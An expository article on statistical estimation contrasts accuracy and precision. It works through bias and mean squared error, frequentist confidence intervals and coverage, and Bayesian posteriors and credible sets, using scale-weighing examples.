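# Accuracy and precision in estimates: what Bayesian credible sets and frequentist sampling distributions measure

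## Being close to the truth and being tightly determined

In statistics and in the science of measurement, accuracy is the closeness of an estimate to the true value of a quantity, and precision is the closeness of repeated estimates to one another. Estimates can have one without the other. For example, a kitchen scale that is out of adjustment may give the same wrong reading ten times in a row. Researchers usually attach an interval to an estimate to show its uncertainty, and the width of the interval describes how tightly the data determine the estimate. The width also describes how close the estimate is to the truth only if certain assumptions hold, and researchers often cannot check those assumptions with the data.

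Statisticians have two main ways of constructing such intervals. Frequentists treat the unknown quantity as fixed and build confidence sets by working out how the estimate would vary if someone collected the data repeatedly. Bayesians take the data as fixed and give the unknown quantity a probability distribution, from which they construct credible sets.

### Parameters, models and estimators

Suppose someone wants to estimate the mass of a metal block from readings on a scale. The mass is the parameter, θ, and its actual value is θ0. A statistical model is a set of assumptions about how the data arise. It gives a probability distribution of the readings for each possible value of θ. In a simple model of a scale, each reading equals the true mass plus a random error, and the errors are independent with mean zero.

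An estimator is a rule that turns data into a number, such as "take the mean of the readings". The estimate is the number the rule gives for a particular set of data, say 101.3 g. Because the readings vary by chance, the estimator (θ̂) is a random quantity with its own distribution. The estimate and its error are both fixed, though the error is unknown.

Two numbers describe most of what matters about an estimator. Write E for the long-run average over repeated samples. Then

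bias = E[θ̂] − θ0

variance = E[(θ̂ − E[θ̂])²]

Bias is the gap between the estimator's long-run average and the truth. Variance is the estimator's average squared distance from that long-run average, and its square root, the standard deviation, is in the same units as the parameter. The true value θ0 appears only in the formula for bias, so an experimenter can estimate the variance from the scatter of independent readings without knowing the truth. Those readings alone give no information about the bias.

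About 68% of draws from a normal distribution (the bell curve) fall within one standard deviation of its mean, and 95% fall within 1.96 standard deviations. This is why researchers commonly report an estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the estimator's standard deviation. If the estimator is normally distributed and unbiased, that interval contains θ0 in 95% of repeated samples. If the estimator is normal but biased, the interval still contains its long-run average 95% of the time, but that average differs from θ0.

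### Competing uses of "accuracy"

Eisenhart (1963), in *Realistic Evaluation of the Precision and Accuracy of Instrument Calibration Systems*, insisted that accuracy concerns "closeness to the truth" and precision only "closeness together". Everyday speech and many dictionaries treat the two words as near synonyms. He borrowed an illustration from R. B. Murphy, who had written about both words in 1961. A marksman who puts every shot into a small circle is precise wherever the circle lies. If the rifle is out of adjustment and the circle sits well away from the bull's-eye, the results are inaccurate, no matter how good the marksman is.

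Technical writers have not agreed on what "accuracy" should cover. Some writers in the 1950s and early 1960s used it to mean only the absence of bias, so that the less biased of two instruments was the more accurate, however much its readings scattered. This usage simplifies the discussion, but Murphy objected, and Eisenhart agreed, that "bias" and "systematic error" already describe this property, and that a writer who also uses "accuracy" for it has no word left for the overall error.

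The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) now agrees with Murphy. In its *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (ISO 5725-1, 2023), accuracy is the closeness of a test result to the true value, and combines trueness and precision. Trueness is the closeness of the expectation of the results, meaning their long-run average, to the true value. Precision is the closeness of independent results to one another under stipulated conditions. ISO explains that "accuracy" once covered only trueness, and that some professions, including medicine and law, had objected to "bias", so the committee coined "trueness" as a positive term for the same property.

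Accuracy, trueness and precision have these ISO senses below, with bias as the failure of trueness. (Statisticians, Bayesians especially, also use "precision" as a technical name for 1/variance.)

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) maintains the reference vocabulary of measurement science. According to JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.13 measurement accuracy*, accuracy is not a quantity and cannot be given a number, and a 2016 annotation adds that no established method exists for giving it a value. One reason is that people apply the word to a single measured value, to a set of values and to an instrument. Statisticians do give accuracy a number, but only for an estimator under a model, where the average over repeated samples has a definite meaning. Eisenhart likewise treated precision and systematic error as properties of a measurement process, not of any one measurement.

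A quantity may also have more than one possible "true value". Eisenhart's example was the length of a gage block, a small metal block that machinists use as a length standard. Because its ends are neither perfectly flat nor perfectly parallel, its length could mean the distance between the outermost points, between two average planes, or between two ideal flats that just touch it. The choice depends on what the block is for, and Eisenhart would have preferred the term "target value". An estimator can therefore be unbiased for one target and biased for another with the same data. A 2026 draft of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* partly accommodates this by defining accuracy and trueness in terms of reference values, which include true values.

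### Mean squared error

The usual measure of an estimator's accuracy is its mean squared error, the long-run average of the squared distance between the estimator and the truth:

MSE = E[(θ̂ − θ0)²]

It splits exactly into a part for trueness and a part for precision. Let m stand for E[θ̂], the estimator's long-run average. The error is then the sum of two pieces,

θ̂ − θ0 = (θ̂ − m) + (m − θ0)

and squaring it gives

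(θ̂ − θ0)² = (θ̂ − m)² + 2(θ̂ − m)(m − θ0) + (m − θ0)²

Now take the long-run average of each term. The first becomes the variance. The last is the square of the bias, a constant, and averaging leaves it alone. In the middle term, m − θ0 is a constant and θ̂ − m averages to zero, because m is by definition the average of θ̂. The middle term therefore vanishes, and

MSE = bias² + variance

The root mean squared error (RMSE) has the same units as the parameter. For an unbiased estimator, it equals the estimator's standard deviation.

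Accepting some bias can reduce an estimator's mean squared error. Suppose an analyst estimates the variance of a normal distribution from ten readings. The standard estimator adds up the squared deviations from the sample mean and divides by 9, which makes it unbiased. Dividing by 11 instead gives an estimate that is on average 18% too low, but it reduces the mean squared error by 18% because the gain in precision outweighs the loss in trueness.

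### Two scales

Two hypothetical laboratory scales have normal, independent errors. Scale A has no bias, and its readings have a standard deviation of 5 g. Scale B reads 4 g too high on average, with a standard deviation of 1 g. For a single weighing, scale A has an RMSE of 5 g and scale B has an RMSE of √(4² + 1²) = √17, or about 4.12 g, so scale B is more accurate despite its bias.

With repeated weighings the order changes. The variance of a sum of independent readings is the sum of their variances, so the mean of n readings has variance nσ²/n² = σ²/n and standard deviation σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of one reading. The standard deviation of an estimator is called its standard error. Averaging four readings halves the standard error, and averaging 144 cuts it to a twelfth. Averaging doesn't change the bias, because every reading has the same bias.

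| | Bias (g) | Standard deviation (g) | RMSE (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale A, one weighing | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Scale B, one weighing | 4 | 1 | 4.12 |
| Scale A, mean of 25 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Scale B, mean of 25 | 4 | 0.2 | 4.00 |

Two weighings are enough to bring scale A's RMSE below scale B's (3.54 g against 4.06 g). Scale B's RMSE never falls below 4 g, no matter how many times someone uses the scale.

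Someone who saw only the intervals from the two scales would pick the wrong one, scale B, because its interval is narrower. After 25 weighings, the 1.96 rule gives an interval of about ±2 g around the mean for scale A, which contains the true mass 95% of the time. The interval for scale B is only about ±0.4 g, but its centre is on average 4 g above the truth, which is 20 standard errors. It would contain the true mass only if the mean of the readings fell more than 18 standard errors below its own average, which in practice never happens.

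Scale B's advantage for a single weighing, 4.12 against 5 for scale A, depends on squaring the errors. Scale A comes within 1 g of the truth in about 16% of weighings, compared with about 0.1% for scale B. But scale A is also off by more than 6 g in 23% of weighings, compared with only 2% for scale B, and squaring gives those large errors much more weight. Without squaring, the average sizes of the errors are almost equal, at 3.99 g for A and 4.00 g for B.

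Eisenhart ran into the same difficulty when he compared an unbiased process whose standard deviation was 2.5 units with one that had a bias of 4 units and a standard deviation of only 0.2. Following an earlier argument by a General Simon, he leaned towards calling the biased process more accurate because the wide spread of the unbiased one more than covered its range, though he granted that not everyone would agree. Mean squared error gives the opposite ranking, with an RMSE of 2.5 for the unbiased process and about 4.0 for the biased one. Eisenhart was right that accuracy has no single comprehensive measure comparable to the standard deviation for imprecision. Mean squared error is a convenient convention that splits cleanly into variance and squared bias, and it fits best where large errors do disproportionate harm.

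His practical advice applies under either measure. People can rarely measure the same thing many times, so being right on average may not help them much. He described a duck hunter who fired one swarm of shot ahead of the duck and one behind it. The hunter lost the duck, but could say that in theory he had hit it "on the average".

### When precision is evidence of accuracy

We can see scatter in the data but not bias, so we may be tempted to use scatter to judge bias. If ten answers to a question agree closely, is their average more likely to be right than the average of ten answers that disagree?

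An estimator that scatters widely cannot be accurate in the long-run sense. Its mean squared error is bias² plus variance, and bias² is at least zero, so the RMSE can never be smaller than the standard deviation. But a small standard deviation does not imply accuracy without some further premise. For example, someone who answers "zero" to every question is perfectly precise but wrong whenever the true value isn't zero.

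Precision is a good stand-in for accuracy only if the bias is small relative to the standard deviation. If the bias is at most a third of the standard deviation, the RMSE exceeds the standard deviation by no more than about 5%. This condition gets harder to meet as data accumulate, because averaging shrinks the standard error but not the bias. For example, if a scale has a bias of 0.5 g and a standard deviation of 5 g, the bias is negligible for one weighing. For the mean of 100 weighings, the standard error is 0.5 g, as large as the bias, and for the mean of 10,000 it is a tenth of the bias. A very small standard error is therefore a reason to be more suspicious of bias, which may now be most of the error.

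How the answers were produced also matters. Suppose each answer is the truth plus an error that all the answers share and a separate error of its own. The scatter reflects only the separate errors, and averaging reduces only those. When one person answers the same question repeatedly, the errors caused by that person's habits are shared, so the scatter doesn't show them. When different people answer independently, the errors caused by their personal habits add to the scatter and partly cancel in the average, while the mistakes they all make remain. The second set of answers will probably look less precise, but its average may well be closer to the truth. If the people confer first, they may converge without getting any closer to the truth, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

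Measurement scientists build this reasoning into their procedures. ISO distinguishes repeatability, which is precision with the same operator, equipment and place over a short time, from reproducibility, which is precision across different laboratories, operators and equipment. An error peculiar to one laboratory doesn't show up in tests of repeatability, but it adds to the scatter in tests of reproducibility. Neither test reveals an error in the method that every laboratory shares. Eisenhart quotes the astronomer George Airy, who warned as early as 1861 that observations may agree within each day and still differ from day to day by more than expected, perhaps because of some constant error special to the day.

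Finding a shared error requires information from outside the readings. The simplest remedy is calibration. If the owner of scale B weighs a known reference mass 25 times, the average excess gives the 4 g bias with a standard error of 0.2 g. Subtracting this estimate from later readings reduces the RMSE for a single weighing from 4.12 g to about 1.02 g, far better than scale A. This works only if the reference value is right and the bias is the same for the new object. Corrections also tend to remove less error than their names suggest. Eisenhart notes that Albert Michelson corrected for temperature when he measured the speed of light in 1879, but the results still varied with temperature. The corrections accounted for thermal expansion but not for humidity, which varied with temperature and changed how the air bent light.

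Close agreement among readings can also be some evidence of accuracy, because a careful observer may reduce both scatter and bias. The strength of that evidence is an empirical question and differs between fields, and it weakens once people pursue agreement for its own sake. Where no good reference exists, the experimenter has to judge how large the bias could be. Eisenhart concluded that confidence limits can express the inaccuracy of a final result only in the rare cases where the possible systematic error is negligible compared with the imprecision. The same concern applies to the error bars on published measurements.

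Bias, variance and mean squared error are averages over possible samples, with the parameter fixed. But the person at the scale has only one set of readings and wants to know what the mass is likely to be given those readings. The two sources of randomness to compare are therefore the variation in the estimator from sample to sample when the parameter is fixed, and the uncertainty that remains about the parameter after observing a single sample.

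## The sampling distribution: a fixed parameter and a random estimator

Frequentists study how the estimator varies from sample to sample. The teaching notes *Bayesian and Frequentist Estimation and Inference* describe this as its behaviour under repeated measurement.

### From repeated samples to a standard error

Suppose readings follow a normal distribution with a known standard deviation of 10 and an unknown mean θ, and an analyst averages 25 independent readings. To see how far this average might be from θ, the analyst fixes θ at some value, say 100, and imagines drawing many samples of 25. The distribution of their averages is the sampling distribution of the estimator. Here it is normal with mean 100, and its standard deviation, called the standard error, is 10/√25 = 2. If θ were 250, the distribution would be centered at 250 with the same spread.

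In the frequentist construction, the true value is fixed and only the estimate varies across repeated samples, all but one of which are hypothetical. Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, treated the data as a random sample from a "hypothetical infinite population". He complained that statisticians used one word, such as "mean", for both the true value and their estimate of it, and that some wrote as though the true value were itself subject to error.

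Fisher thought that practical statisticians must often ask what population their data are a random sample of. The answer can change the standard error, much as ISO's repeatability and reproducibility can differ for the same method. Suppose the 25 readings come from one laboratory, and that bias varies between laboratories with a standard deviation of 2. For the same data, the standard error is 2 if the imagined repetitions all take place in that laboratory, and √(2² + 2²), or about 2.83, if each uses a new one. In *Theory of statistical estimation*, Fisher (1925) conceded that the idea of an infinite hypothetical population needed "a more precise logical specification".

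### From a standard error to an interval

The analyst doesn't know θ, and so doesn't know where the sampling distribution lies. The usual way round this is to find a pivot, a quantity that combines the data and the parameter but whose distribution does not depend on the parameter. Here the pivot is

Z = (x̄ − θ)/2

where x̄ is the average of the readings. Z has a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) whatever θ is, so

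P(−1.96 ≤ (x̄ − θ)/2 ≤ 1.96) = 0.95

Multiplying through by 2 and rearranging gives

P(x̄ − 3.92 ≤ θ ≤ x̄ + 3.92) = 0.95

The endpoints of this interval are random, but θ is fixed. If the average is 103.1, the interval runs from 99.18 to 107.02.

If the standard deviation is also unknown, the analyst replaces it with the sample standard deviation s. The ratio (x̄ − θ)/(s/√n) varies more than Z does, because s varies too. In 1908 William Gosset, who published as "Student", worked out the distribution of such a ratio for normal data. The distribution depends on the number of readings but not on either unknown, so the ratio is also a pivot. The multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.06 for 25 readings and to 2.78 for five. Keeping 1.96 would give coverage of about 94% with 25 readings and 88% with five.

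### Neyman's confidence sets

The general definition comes from Neyman (1937), in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation*. A confidence interval has a lower limit L and an upper limit U, both computed from the data X, such that

Pθ(L(X) ≤ θ ≤ U(X)) = 0.95 for every possible θ

where Pθ is the probability when θ is the true value. The equation must also hold whatever the values of any other unknown parameters. "For every possible θ" is the demanding part. Someone who always reports the interval from 99 to 101 has perfect coverage when θ is 100 and none when it is 200.

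Neyman also showed how to construct such intervals. For each possible value of θ, the statistician chooses a set of possible data that has probability 0.95 under that value, and then collects all the values of θ whose sets contain the observed data. This collection leaves out the true value only if the data fall outside the set chosen for that value, which happens 5% of the time. In the normal example, the set for each θ consists of all averages within 3.92 of θ, so the interval is x̄ ± 3.92.

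Intervals with the same coverage can differ in width. In one of Neyman's examples, two readings come from a uniform distribution between 0 and θ. An analyst can build an interval with exactly 95% coverage from the sum of the readings or from the larger reading alone. With readings of 3 and 5, the sum gives an interval from 4.5 to 35.8, and the larger reading gives one from 5 to 22.4. Neyman proposed measuring the "accuracy" of estimation by the length of the intervals, but length at a given coverage measures precision.

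Neyman told the practical statistician to perform the experiment, calculate the limits, and state that θ lies between them. A statistician who always follows this rule with 95% intervals will be right about 95% of the time. This holds even across different problems with different parameters, as long as each procedure has the stated coverage. Neyman added in a footnote that the data must follow the assumed probability law.

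Suppose the calculated limits are 1 and 2. Neyman denied that there is now a 95% probability that θ lies between them. The parameter is a constant that either lies there or does not, much as the thousandth decimal of π was unknown to him but not random. He compared the statistician to the organiser of a game of chance, who knows how often the bank will win whatever the gamblers bet on, but who cannot guess how they have bet from where the roulette ball stopped. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) quotes a later passage in which Neyman wrote that we "decide to behave as if" we knew that the interval contained the true value, and that this decision involves no belief about θ.

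The long-run reading met resistance from the start. The statistician Arthur Bowley wondered whether Neyman's "confidence" was a "confidence trick", since people wanted to know the chance that the parameter was within these particular limits. Some frequentists also find this reading incomplete. The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2012), in *Comments on Wasserman's "what is Bayesian/frequentist inference?"*, argues that good long-run error rates are necessary but are a by-product of a deeper aim, judging how capable a method was of exposing a mistake in the case at hand. The statistician Larry Wasserman replied that he puts valid coverage first and then looks for short intervals. Mayo and Wasserman can accept the same interval with the same coverage but disagree about how to describe its purpose, which matters most when someone has to interpret a single result.

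### Fisher information and large samples

Exact pivots are rare outside a few simple models. For most others, statisticians use an approximation that improves as the sample grows. It starts from the likelihood, the probability (or probability density) of the observed data under each possible value of θ. The maximum likelihood estimator picks the value of θ that makes this largest. If f(X; θ) is the density of one observation, the Fisher information in that observation is

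I(θ) = E[(∂ log f(X; θ)/∂θ)²] = −E[∂² log f(X; θ)/∂θ²]

The second form, which equals the first under mild conditions, is the average curvature of the log-likelihood. If the curvature is high, the data become much less probable as θ moves away from the peak, and the estimate varies little from sample to sample.

The link to the standard error takes a few lines. Let S(θ) be the derivative of the log-likelihood for all n observations. It is zero at the estimate θ̂, because that is where the likelihood peaks. Near the true value, S(θ) is roughly a straight line with slope −nI(θ0), so

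0 = S(θ̂) ≈ S(θ0) − nI(θ0)(θ̂ − θ0)

and therefore

θ̂ − θ0 ≈ S(θ0)/(nI(θ0))

S(θ0) is a sum of n independent terms, each with mean 0 and variance I(θ0). By the central limit theorem, such a sum is approximately normal in large samples, here with variance nI(θ0). Dividing by nI(θ0) leaves a variance of 1/(nI(θ0)). The analyst doesn't know θ0, but can put the estimate in its place to get the usual asymptotic 95% set:

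θ̂ ± 1.96/√(nI(θ̂))

In the normal example, I is 1/10² = 0.01 and nI is 0.25, so the standard error is again 2 and the interval ±3.92.

Under regularity conditions, no unbiased estimator can have a variance below 1/(nI). Other estimators may also converge to the true value without using all the information in the data. One of Fisher's examples was estimating the standard deviation of a normal distribution from either the average absolute deviation or the average squared deviation. Both methods converge to the true value as the sample grows, but the first needs 14% more observations to match the precision of the second.

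### What "asymptotic" promises

The asymptotic set's coverage approaches 95% as n grows. We can't tell from this limit how large n must be for the coverage to be close to 95%, and the required n may depend on θ, which is unknown.

Estimating a proportion p from n trials shows the problem. The information is 1/(p(1 − p)), so the set is p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). Suppose p is 0.01 and n is 100. There is a 37% chance of no successes, in which case p̂ is 0 and the formula gives an interval of zero width at 0, which does not contain p. The coverage is therefore only about 63%. With 10,000 trials, the coverage is close to 95% at p = 0.01 but about 63% at p = 0.0001. However large the sample, the coverage is this low for some p and lower for smaller values.

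Coverage converges pointwise if it approaches 95% at each fixed θ as the sample grows. It converges uniformly if the largest gap from 95%, over all possible θ, shrinks to zero, so that some sample size brings coverage close to 95% for every θ. The coverage of the interval for a proportion converges pointwise but not uniformly, so the analyst would need to know θ to tell whether the sample is large enough.

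The term *asymptotic confidence set* often covers both convergence at each parameter value and uniform convergence. *Limit Theory under Network Dependence and Nonstationarity* (2023) reserves it for uniform convergence, because convergence at each value does not guarantee a valid set. *On the Precise Asymptotics of Universal Inference* (2025) distinguishes uniformly valid sets, which may cover the truth more often than stated, from uniformly exact sets, whose coverage approaches the stated level in the limit.

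Kasy (2015), in *Uniformity and the delta method*, proves that if a statistic converges uniformly to a pivot with a continuous distribution, confidence sets built from that statistic have the right coverage uniformly. He traces many failures to straight-line approximations, like the one in the derivation above, that break down in part of the parameter space. One example is an estimate that divides by something close to zero, as with "weak instruments" in economics. An instrument is a variable that shifts a treatment and affects the outcome only through that treatment. The estimated effect is the instrument's covariance with the outcome divided by its covariance with the treatment. If the instrument barely shifts the treatment, the denominator is near zero and the normal approximation can be poor even in a very large sample.

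Neyman's construction avoids the trouble with proportions because it can use exact binomial probabilities for each p. With no successes in 100 trials, it gives an interval from 0 to about 3.6% instead of one with zero width. The coverage is at least 95% for every p and n, and usually somewhat more because the number of successes has to be a whole number.

### Estimating the sampling distribution

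The sampling distribution depends on the process that produced the data, which the analyst does not know. The analyst can estimate that process and then calculate as if the estimate were true, for example by using s in place of the standard deviation or θ̂ in place of θ0. The statistician Bradley Efron calls this the plug-in principle.

Efron's bootstrap, introduced in 1979, applies the principle by simulation. The analyst draws 25 values at random from the 25 readings, putting each one back before drawing the next, and recalculates the estimate. After doing this perhaps 1,000 times, the analyst takes the standard deviation of the 1,000 results as the standard error. The bootstrap is useful for estimators such as the median, whose standard error has no simple formula.

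The simulated estimates cluster around the original estimate, not the true value, θ. If θ is 100 and the original average is 103.1, the bootstrap averages will centre on 103.1. In an exercise in the textbook chapter *Quantifying Uncertainty Via the Bootstrap*, students see this shift. The remedy is to use the difference between each simulated estimate and the original to approximate the difference between the original and θ. This approximation is likely to be best for pivots, whose distribution stays the same when an estimated value replaces the true one.

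The bootstrap can reveal bias from the estimator's arithmetic but not bias in the readings. For example, it can reveal the downward bias from dividing a sum of squared deviations by n when estimating a variance. But if every reading from a scale is 4 g too high, so is every value in every simulated sample.

### Bias and coverage

A standard error measures only precision, so a constant bias doesn't change it. Coverage is how often an interval contains θ0 over repeated samples. The interval θ̂ ± 1.96 standard errors has 95% coverage only if the long-run average of θ̂ is at or very near θ0.

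The cost of bias is easy to calculate if the estimator is normal and its standard error is right. Suppose the bias is b standard errors. The interval then contains θ0 only if the estimator's random error, in standard errors, lies between −1.96 − b and 1.96 − b. Writing Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal quantity falls below z,

coverage = Φ(1.96 − b) − Φ(−1.96 − b)

The table applies this to the example with a standard error of 2. The last column shows the number of readings at which a fixed bias of 1 equals the same number of standard errors.

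| Bias in standard errors | Bias when the standard error is 2 | RMSE when the standard error is 2 | Coverage of the nominal 95% interval | Readings at which a fixed bias of 1 has this effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 95% | – |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.24 | 92% | 25 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.83 | 83% | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.47 | 48% | 400 |
| 3 | 6 | 6.32 | 15% | 900 |

With 25 readings, the analyst reports ±3.92 in all of these cases. A bias of half a standard error lowers coverage only slightly, because the interval misses more often on one side but less often on the other. Coverage falls quickly once the bias exceeds one standard error. With 900 readings and a bias of 1, the interval shrinks to ±0.65 and misses the truth 85% of the time. The estimate's RMSE falls from 2.24 with 25 readings to about 1.05 with 900, so the estimate is more accurate even though its interval contains the truth less often.

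The textbook chapter *Precision and accuracy* teaches that the way researchers select a survey sample affects its accuracy, by which it means trueness, while the size of the sample affects precision. If a pollster reaches the wrong mix of people, interviewing more of the same mix makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

If an analyst knows that an estimator's bias is at most B in either direction, widening the interval to θ̂ ± (B + 1.96 standard errors) keeps its coverage at 95% or more. With a standard error of 2 and a bias of at most 4, the interval is θ̂ ± 7.92 instead of θ̂ ± 3.92.

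## The posterior: fixed data and a random parameter

The coverage of a confidence interval describes the procedure, not the particular limits it gives. Bayesians want the probability that the parameter lies between those limits. To get it, they give the parameter a probability distribution before seeing the data, then update that distribution with the observed data.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

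The prior, π(θ), is a probability distribution over the possible values of the parameter, and expresses what the analyst knows or assumes before seeing the data. The likelihood of the observed data x, p(x | θ), is the same function that frequentists maximize to get an estimate. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the result so that it sums to one:

π(θ | x) = p(x | θ)π(θ)/m(x)

Here m(x) is the sum (or integral) of p(x | θ)π(θ) over every possible θ, and π(θ | x) is the posterior. A value of θ has a high posterior probability if, compared with the alternatives, it was plausible beforehand and makes the observed data probable.

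*Bayesian and Frequentist Estimation and Inference* also describes the posterior as the result of a simulation, using election audits as its example. The auditor simulates a huge number of elections from the prior, audits each one, and discards those whose audit data differ from the real data. The posterior probability that the reported winner really won is the share of the remaining elections in which that candidate won. Like Fisher's infinite population, these elections are hypothetical, but the parameter varies across them while the data stay the same.

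If the prior and the readings are both normal, so is the posterior. *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) derives the posterior mean as a weighted average of the prior mean and the average reading, with weights proportional to 1/variance. The 25 readings have an average of 103.1 and a standard error of 2. If the prior has mean 95 and standard deviation 4, the prior and data weights are in the ratio 1/16 to 1/4, so the data get 80% of the weight. The posterior mean is 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 103.1 = 101.48, and the posterior variance is 1/(1/16 + 1/4) = 3.2, so the standard deviation is 1.79.

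The posterior is narrower than either the prior or the sampling distribution because it combines the information in both. But in this model, its width doesn't depend on whether the prior and the data agree. If the readings had averaged 140, the posterior mean would have been 131 and the standard deviation would still have been 1.79. The central 95% of the posterior would have run from about 127.5 to 134.5, far from the prior mean and more than two standard errors below the average reading.

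A narrow posterior also does not show how much of its precision came from the data. The statistician Lucien Le Cam gave the example of a coin whose probability of heads, θ, has a posterior proportional to θ¹⁰⁰(1 − θ)¹⁰⁰. This posterior could result from a flat prior and 200 tosses, half of them heads, or it could be the prior of someone who hasn't tossed the coin.

### Credible sets

A 95% credible set is any set that contains 95% of the posterior probability. Many sets do, so the analyst needs a rule for choosing one. An equal-tailed interval leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end. A highest-density set includes the values with the highest posterior density until it contains 95% of the probability, which makes it the smallest set with that credibility. For a normal posterior, the two rules give the same interval. In the example with an average reading of 103.1, that interval is 101.48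 ± 3.51, or 97.97 to 104.99.

Equal-tailed and highest-density intervals can differ when the posterior is lopsided. Suppose 100 trials produce no successes, and the prior for the success rate is uniform between 0 and 1. The posterior density is highest at zero and falls steadily from there, yet the 95% equal-tailed interval, which runs from 0.025% to 3.6%, excludes zero. The 95% highest-density interval runs from zero to 2.9%. However, highest-density intervals depend on how the analyst expresses the parameter. Squaring the limits of an equal-tailed interval for a standard deviation gives the equal-tailed interval for the variance, but this generally doesn't work for highest-density intervals.

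We can calculate the posterior probability, or credibility, of any set, including a confidence set. We can also calculate the coverage of a credible set.

### What is random about the parameter

Most Bayesians, like frequentists, think the mass of a block has a single value. They also give that value a probability distribution, and what the distribution means depends on how they interpret probability.

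The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti held that probability is a person's degree of belief, not a property of the world. Wagenmakers, in *Probability Does Not Exist (Part III)*, reproduces part of a 1974 preface in which de Finetti wrote "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST". Neyman had pointed out that an unknown digit of π is not random. De Finetti thought this made no difference to someone forecasting the digits in a table, who is in the same position whether the digits are random or are the 2001st to 3000th decimals of π. Some Bayesians, including Harold Jeffreys, disagreed. Jeffreys refused to give a probability of 0.1 to the 10,000th digit of e being a 5, because mathematics already determines the digit.

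If probability is belief, a 95% credible set is one that the analyst would bet contains the parameter, at odds of 19 to 1. The usual argument for obeying the rules of probability is that someone who breaks them can accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But beliefs that obey the rules can still have little to do with the facts. *Bayesian and Frequentist Estimation and Inference* describes one analyst who is 99.9% sure that the load on a structure will be under 10% of its breaking strength, and another who, because of a different prior, is 99.9% sure that it will be over 90%. Both analyses are correct if each prior describes the analyst's beliefs, but that doesn't tell an engineer whether the structure is safe.

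The physicist E. T. Jaynes wanted probabilities to depend on information, so that two rational people with the same information would ideally assign the same probabilities (Costa, 2026, *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST"*). In *Probability Theory as Logic*, Jaynes (1990) accused statisticians of a "mind projection fallacy" when they treated randomness as a real property of nature.

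One difficulty with this view is that what an analyst knows may not determine a particular prior. Suppose an analyst knows only that θ lies between −1 and 1. A uniform prior gives a 90% probability that θ is more than 0.1 away from zero, which the analyst had no reason to believe, even though the prior looks neutral. More parameters make this worse. If 100 unknowns are the coordinates of a point inside a 100-dimensional ball of radius 1, a uniform prior gives a probability of more than 99% that the point is within 0.05 of the surface.

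A parameter can also be random in the ordinary sense. Blocks from a factory vary in mass, and the block on the scale is a draw from that population. Berger (2022), in *Four Types of Frequentism and Their Interplay with Bayesianism*, mentions assembly lines, where past records show how often the line is out of alignment. In "empirical Bayes" analysis, statisticians estimate the distribution of the parameters from many related problems. Such a prior describes frequencies, so further records can show that it is wrong. Frequentists accept Bayes' rule here, but dispute its use for quantities such as the speed of light, which nobody drew from a known population.

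### One joint distribution

The arithmetic is the same whatever the prior means. Suppose θ has two possible values, A and B, and an experiment has three possible outcomes with these probabilities:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If θ is A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| If θ is B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

An analyst reports {A} after outcome 1, {A, B} after outcome 2 and {B} after outcome 3. If θ is A, the reported set contains θ after outcomes 1 and 2, which together have a probability of 0.9. If θ is B, the set contains θ after outcomes 2 and 3, which also have a probability of 0.9. The coverage is 90% under each value, so this is a 90% confidence set.

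Credibility requires a prior. Let A and B be two types of block, and suppose that 90% of the factory's blocks are type A. Multiplying the first row by 0.9 and the second by 0.1 gives the joint distribution of the parameter and the data:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Total | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 1.00 |

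We find coverage by fixing θ and working along a row. Dividing the row by its total cancels the prior and gives back the original probabilities, so frequentists need only the first table and don't have to believe in a prior. We find credibility by fixing the outcome and working down a column. After outcome 3, for example, the posterior probability of B is 0.06/0.15, or 40%.

| Outcome | Reported set | Credibility if the prior on A is 0.5 | Credibility if the prior on A is 0.9 |
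|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {A} | 86% | 98% |
| 2 | {A, B} | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | {B} | 86% | 40% |

The coverage is 90% with either prior. After outcome 2 the report cannot be wrong, because it includes both possibilities, but the procedure still has 90% coverage. With the 0.9 prior, about 150 blocks in every 1,000 give outcome 3, and only 60 of those are type B, so the chance of being right about one of these blocks is about 40%, not 90%. Over all 1,000 blocks, the reports are still right about 900 times, as the coverage implies.

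### Why the averages agree

The credibility in the last column ranges from 40% to 100%. Its average, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 0.54 + 0.30 + 0.06 = 0.90, which equals the coverage. The two averages agree for any prior and any rule for reporting sets.

To prove this, let C(x) be the set the analyst reports after seeing x, and let 1[θ ∈ C(x)] be 1 if that set contains θ and 0 if it doesn't. The probability that the report is right, over the whole joint distribution, is

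P = Σθ Σx π(θ) p(x | θ) 1[θ ∈ C(x)]

For each θ, summing p(x | θ) 1[θ ∈ C(x)] over the data gives the coverage at that θ. Therefore

P = Σθ π(θ) × coverage(θ)

By Bayes' rule, π(θ) p(x | θ) is the same as m(x) π(θ | x). If we substitute this and sum over θ first, we get the credibility of the set for each x, and

P = Σx m(x) × credibility(x)

Both averages equal P, so they equal each other. For continuous quantities, integrals replace the sums. *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach* proves this result, which it calls the "average coverage theorem", and extends it to several parameters, where the average has to run over all of them.

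If every set has exactly 95% credibility, the coverage averaged over the prior is also 95%. So if parameters are drawn from the prior and the model is right, 95% credible sets contain the true value 95% of the time.

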